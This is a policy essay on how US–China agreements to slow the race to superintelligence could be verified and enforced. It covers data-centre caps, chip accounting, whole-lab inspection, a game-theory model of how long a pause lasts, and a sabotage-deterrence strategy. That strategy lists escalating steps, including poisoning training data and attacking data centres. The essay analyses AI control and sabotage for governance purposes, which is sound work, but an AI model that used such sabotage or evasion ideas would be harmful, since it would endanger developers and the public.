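*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes one of the simplest limits, an agreement between the United States and China on how many gigawatts of new data centres each could build. According to the proposal, even a crude cap would significantly delay recursive self-improvement, which depends on adding huge amounts of capacity. Other countries could join and would get room to build data centres for their own populations.

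The checks would be modelled on those under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States declare their nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of their nuclear material, monitors it with seals and cameras, and sends inspectors, sometimes at short notice. For AI, states would declare every data centre of a gigawatt or more, and inspectors would count processors and memory instead of uranium. A data centre that size is easier to find than a uranium enrichment plant because it is visible from space and gives off a lot of heat.

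The proposal's claim that the nuclear system has held for more than fifty years is slightly overstated. Before 1991, Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme at a site that IAEA inspectors regularly visited. It could do so because the inspectors looked only at the buildings Iraq had declared.

A bigger problem is that the cap limits new buildings but not what companies do in existing ones. A company that uses half its compute for research could double that amount by turning its customers away, which would make research about 40% faster under the square-root rule. It could also replace its chips with better ones that use the same power. Since Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than American ones, Beijing might consider an equal cap in gigawatts unfair. Still, the cap would slow the growth in compute that companies are counting on, and both governments could use their existing satellites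 to start checking compliance.

### Why better algorithms weaken limits on compute

A better algorithm lets a developer train the same model with less computing power. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, and a dangerous model would need a run eight times that size. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that model will fit under the limit in just under two years. If AI doubles the pace of those improvements, it will fit in less than one year.

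The limit would therefore have to keep falling. In this example, it would have to be about 240 times lower after five years to give the same protection, and by then it might affect many organisations that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Splitting a training run across several sites makes it harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that groups of about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

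*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes limiting training compute, restricting research, and gathering AI hardware into fewer places. Restrictions on research are harder to check, because an idea for a better algorithm can be written in a notebook. But researchers usually need chips to find out whether the idea works. A cap on all research compute would slow that testing, whereas a cap on the size of each training run would still let companies run any number of small experiments. A cap on all research compute should therefore stay effective longer, though it requires much more access to the companies.

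### Four ways to check

Satellite images and electricity records are available now, and the images can be taken without permission. Both work well for finding large buildings but reveal little about what is inside. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate of the compute at Huawei's Horinger site was almost four times their lowest, even though the site's owner was not trying to mislead anyone. Someone cheating could also spread their chips among ordinary-looking buildings.

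Tracking AI chips would solve part of the verification problem. Only a few companies can make advanced ones, so inspectors could compare those companies' production and sales records with the chips each country declared. Scher and Thiergart think this would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. But someone would still have to find the chips already in use, including smuggled ones, and Washington would have to trust or inspect Huawei's records as well as Nvidia's.

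Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for handling superintelligence, shows how demanding such accounts could be. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms-control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to its aim of getting about 99% of the world's AI compute declared and fitted with monitoring equipment. Even the remaining 1% could matter. If all of it were in China, which had about 12% of the world's compute in 2025, it would be a twelfth of the country's total. A project with a twelfth of the compute would work at about 29% of the speed.

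On-site inspection can show what the chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", with American and Chinese inspectors working inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs and code but not change them, question employees, and visit data centres. AI agents could help them search the records. Inspectors could then check compliance with detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research without supervision. Whole-lab inspection needs no new technology because the companies already keep most of these records.

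The obvious difficulty is that each country would be letting its rival read its companies' secrets. AI Frontiers replies that governments can steal those secrets anyway. That may be true of many of them, but a rival would learn more by receiving all of them in an organised form. If the agreement collapsed, China would restart with a good knowledge of American methods, and the American lead would be shorter than before. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, think arms control is so rare because the openness that proves a country is complying can also make it less secure.

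Checks built into hardware are meant to reveal less. The time a chip takes to answer servers in known places could show roughly where it is. A secure processor attached to the chip could compare the chip's activity with what its owner had declared. Inspectors could also limit how much data passes between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside, enough to answer customers' questions but not to take part efficiently in a large training run.

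Most of this equipment isn't ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes checks on data centres as possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. According to Friedman, Plan A's own assessment is that many essential systems still don't exist. The main weakness is tampering. A government that owned the chips could take them apart, extract their secret keys and make them report false information.

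These methods work better together. If satellite images show a building that is missing from the chip accounts, an inspector can find out why it is there. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower protections to be effective, since a large secret project needs many people to keep quiet.

Some groups want the United States and China to prepare for verification before they reach an agreement. *The Closing Window* suggests that the two countries share the locations of their major data centres, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends using their AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. Chinese and Western researchers have begun some of the groundwork. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues examine how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that the other country could check. They call for more research and testing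 to find arrangements both countries would accept.

### Missiles and germs

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces shows how well verification can work. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and they let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites (*Who Can Say No?*, 2026). By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. American inspectors also lived beside the factory in Votkinsk that had assembled the banned SS-20. Because the factory still made a permitted missile with a similar first stage, the inspectors could check large vehicles leaving the gate and x-ray their cargo.

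The routine inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

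Inspectors can count advanced AI chips much as they counted missiles, because the chips come from a few factories and mostly sit in huge data centres. But missiles have few uses except as weapons, while the same chips can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model, and a count won't show which. A fermenter poses a similar problem because it can make vaccines or anthrax, and it is also harder to spot because it fits inside an ordinary building.

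The West could survive 17 years of uncertainty about Soviet biological weapons because they never gave Moscow a decisive advantage, but an AI agreement might have to expose a violation within months. Inspections also need political will. Moscow resisted them for decades before Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them for the missile treaty.

### An agreement that gets harder to keep

Gan models how long such an agreement could last. The model assumes that one country is six months ahead and that the other initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Both countries agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while they continue safety research. Their compute keeps doubling every six months, so a country that starts cheating later in the pause can move faster. The follower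 would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two.

An inspection standard that was adequate at the start can therefore fail later. If the follower begins cheating after a year and inspectors notice ten months later, they have met a one-year deadline for detection, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they noticed.

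Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 unless the other catches it in time, in which case both race and it gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

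Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will pay up to 1.5 for monitoring. Giving inspectors that 32% chance costs more when they have less time.

| Months into the pause | Follower's time to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

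Cooperation can last until month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. This date is sensitive to the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, close to the end of the pause, but if it costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader takes two months to restart, cooperation can last only until month 10.9. If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify this, cooperation can last until month 25.5.

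Plan A's pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040, so it would need much better terms than Gan's baseline. A cap on new data centres might help, because in Gan's model only the growth of compute shortens the time to catch up. If compute stopped growing, the follower would need as long to catch up in the second year as in the first. The gigawatt cap could therefore be more useful as part of a pause than by itself, though better chips would still add some compute.

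An agreement is also easier to make while China has far fewer chips. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which the countries would not pay for at the baseline cost. Export controls give Beijing a reason to distrust an agreement, but they also give Washington more time to notice a breach.

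In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27% if both do. The joint pause is only slightly better in the first year, but the leader can't safely pause alone for longer. If both countries pause for two years, the chance falls to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the other also finishes, with its weaker safety research, the risk after the same two-year pause is 79%.

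Slowing only American companies could make things worse in this scenario. If China keeps racing, capping the monthly risk from American models raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The cap slows American companies most when their models are already very capable, which gives China time to build models that are just as dangerous.

These numbers are not forecasts. The 18.9 months depends on the values assigned to survival and control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. The 32% chance of detection is also low for something this important. It would deter a calculating government, but one that cheats anyway will probably succeed. Even a 50% chance of catching a cheat that starts on the first day would reduce each country's payoff by 1.56, slightly more than it gains by cooperating, so few presidents would sign an agreement on those terms.

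On the other hand, the model may exaggerate what a cheat would gain, because it treats overtaking the leader's paused AI models as decisive. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats from the start and goes unpunished for all 36 months still loses the race, because the leader restarts with more compute and reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The shorter deadline matters only if a temporary lead lets the follower do lasting harm, for example by disabling the other country's weapons.

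### Threatening sabotage instead

An agreement also needs a credible response to cheating. In Gan's game, the response is to start racing again, which makes sense under the baseline payoffs, where a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. But if a race carries the scenario's 80% risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race. The follower knows this, so monitoring can't deter it, however thorough, until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

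A government in that position could threaten to wreck its rival's project instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the great powers can already do this and that it could hold them back without a treaty. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country's rivals have a reason to stop it from building superintelligence whether or not it could keep control. The strategy sets out steps of increasing severity:

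1. **Espionage.** Spies read the developers' messages and find out what they are building.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders tamper with the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often, so that the results disappoint.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** The attacker disables a data centre's cooling system or a power plant that supplies it.
4. **Physical attacks.** The attacker strikes the data centres or their power plants.
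5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They argue that defence is impractical, because nothing can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, keep AI chips away from rogue states and terrorists, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles.

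*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that threats of sabotage may become the default if governments do nothing else. The idea is attractive largely because it requires no signed agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause because it would forbid abilities that armed forces want. They also expect countries to break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force.

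But it is unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, and a government could set the threshold at a certain amount of compute, a certain skill or a certain degree of automation. Hendrycks and colleagues count defining these thresholds as one of the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical solution. Even METR and Anthropic, with access to internal records, couldn't settle whether Anthropic's progress had doubled by the summer. A foreign spy would have less information and might have to decide much faster.

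Like a treaty, a threat of sabotage therefore works only if a country can detect a rival's project in time, and the country usually has worse information than it would under a treaty. If spies need ten months to discover a project that takes eight, the threat comes too late.

Covert sabotage also makes a poor warning. If the developers think a bug caused a failed training run, they will fix the bug and try again. If they realise it was an attack, they may retaliate. Tampering could make the danger worse, since a model trained on poisoned data might behave badly in ways that neither its developers nor the saboteurs intended.

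An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the fear of pre-emption undoes deterrence, since a government would rather launch an unfinished and unsafe system than come second. The threat of sabotage could also push companies to finish before anyone attacks. It could lead them to hide their work and spread it over many small sites, which would make later inspections harder.

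The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on the risk of war. Under mutual assured destruction, a country can avoid retaliation by not attacking, but under mutual malfunction it faces the threat of a strike for what it may soon be able to do, even if it hasn't attacked anyone. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that carefully designed deterrence might help to discourage racing, despite the danger of preventive war. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Beijing might reasonably doubt that Washington would be more willing to strike now that China can strike back, and if Beijing guessed wrong, an American strike on a data centre could lead to war.

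The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model for covert sabotage, damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. But Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An AI developer could recover much faster than Iran did by restarting a training run from a saved copy, so saboteurs would have to keep attacking, and each attack would risk escalating the conflict.

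Sabotage looks more useful for enforcing inspections than for replacing them. Hendrycks, who also suggested the idea behind whole-lab inspection, wants governments to use the threat of sabotage to demand access to each other's projects. This would help with the unclear red lines, because everyone would see if a government threw out the inspectors. The risk of war would remain, since the other government would still have to decide whether to carry out its threat.
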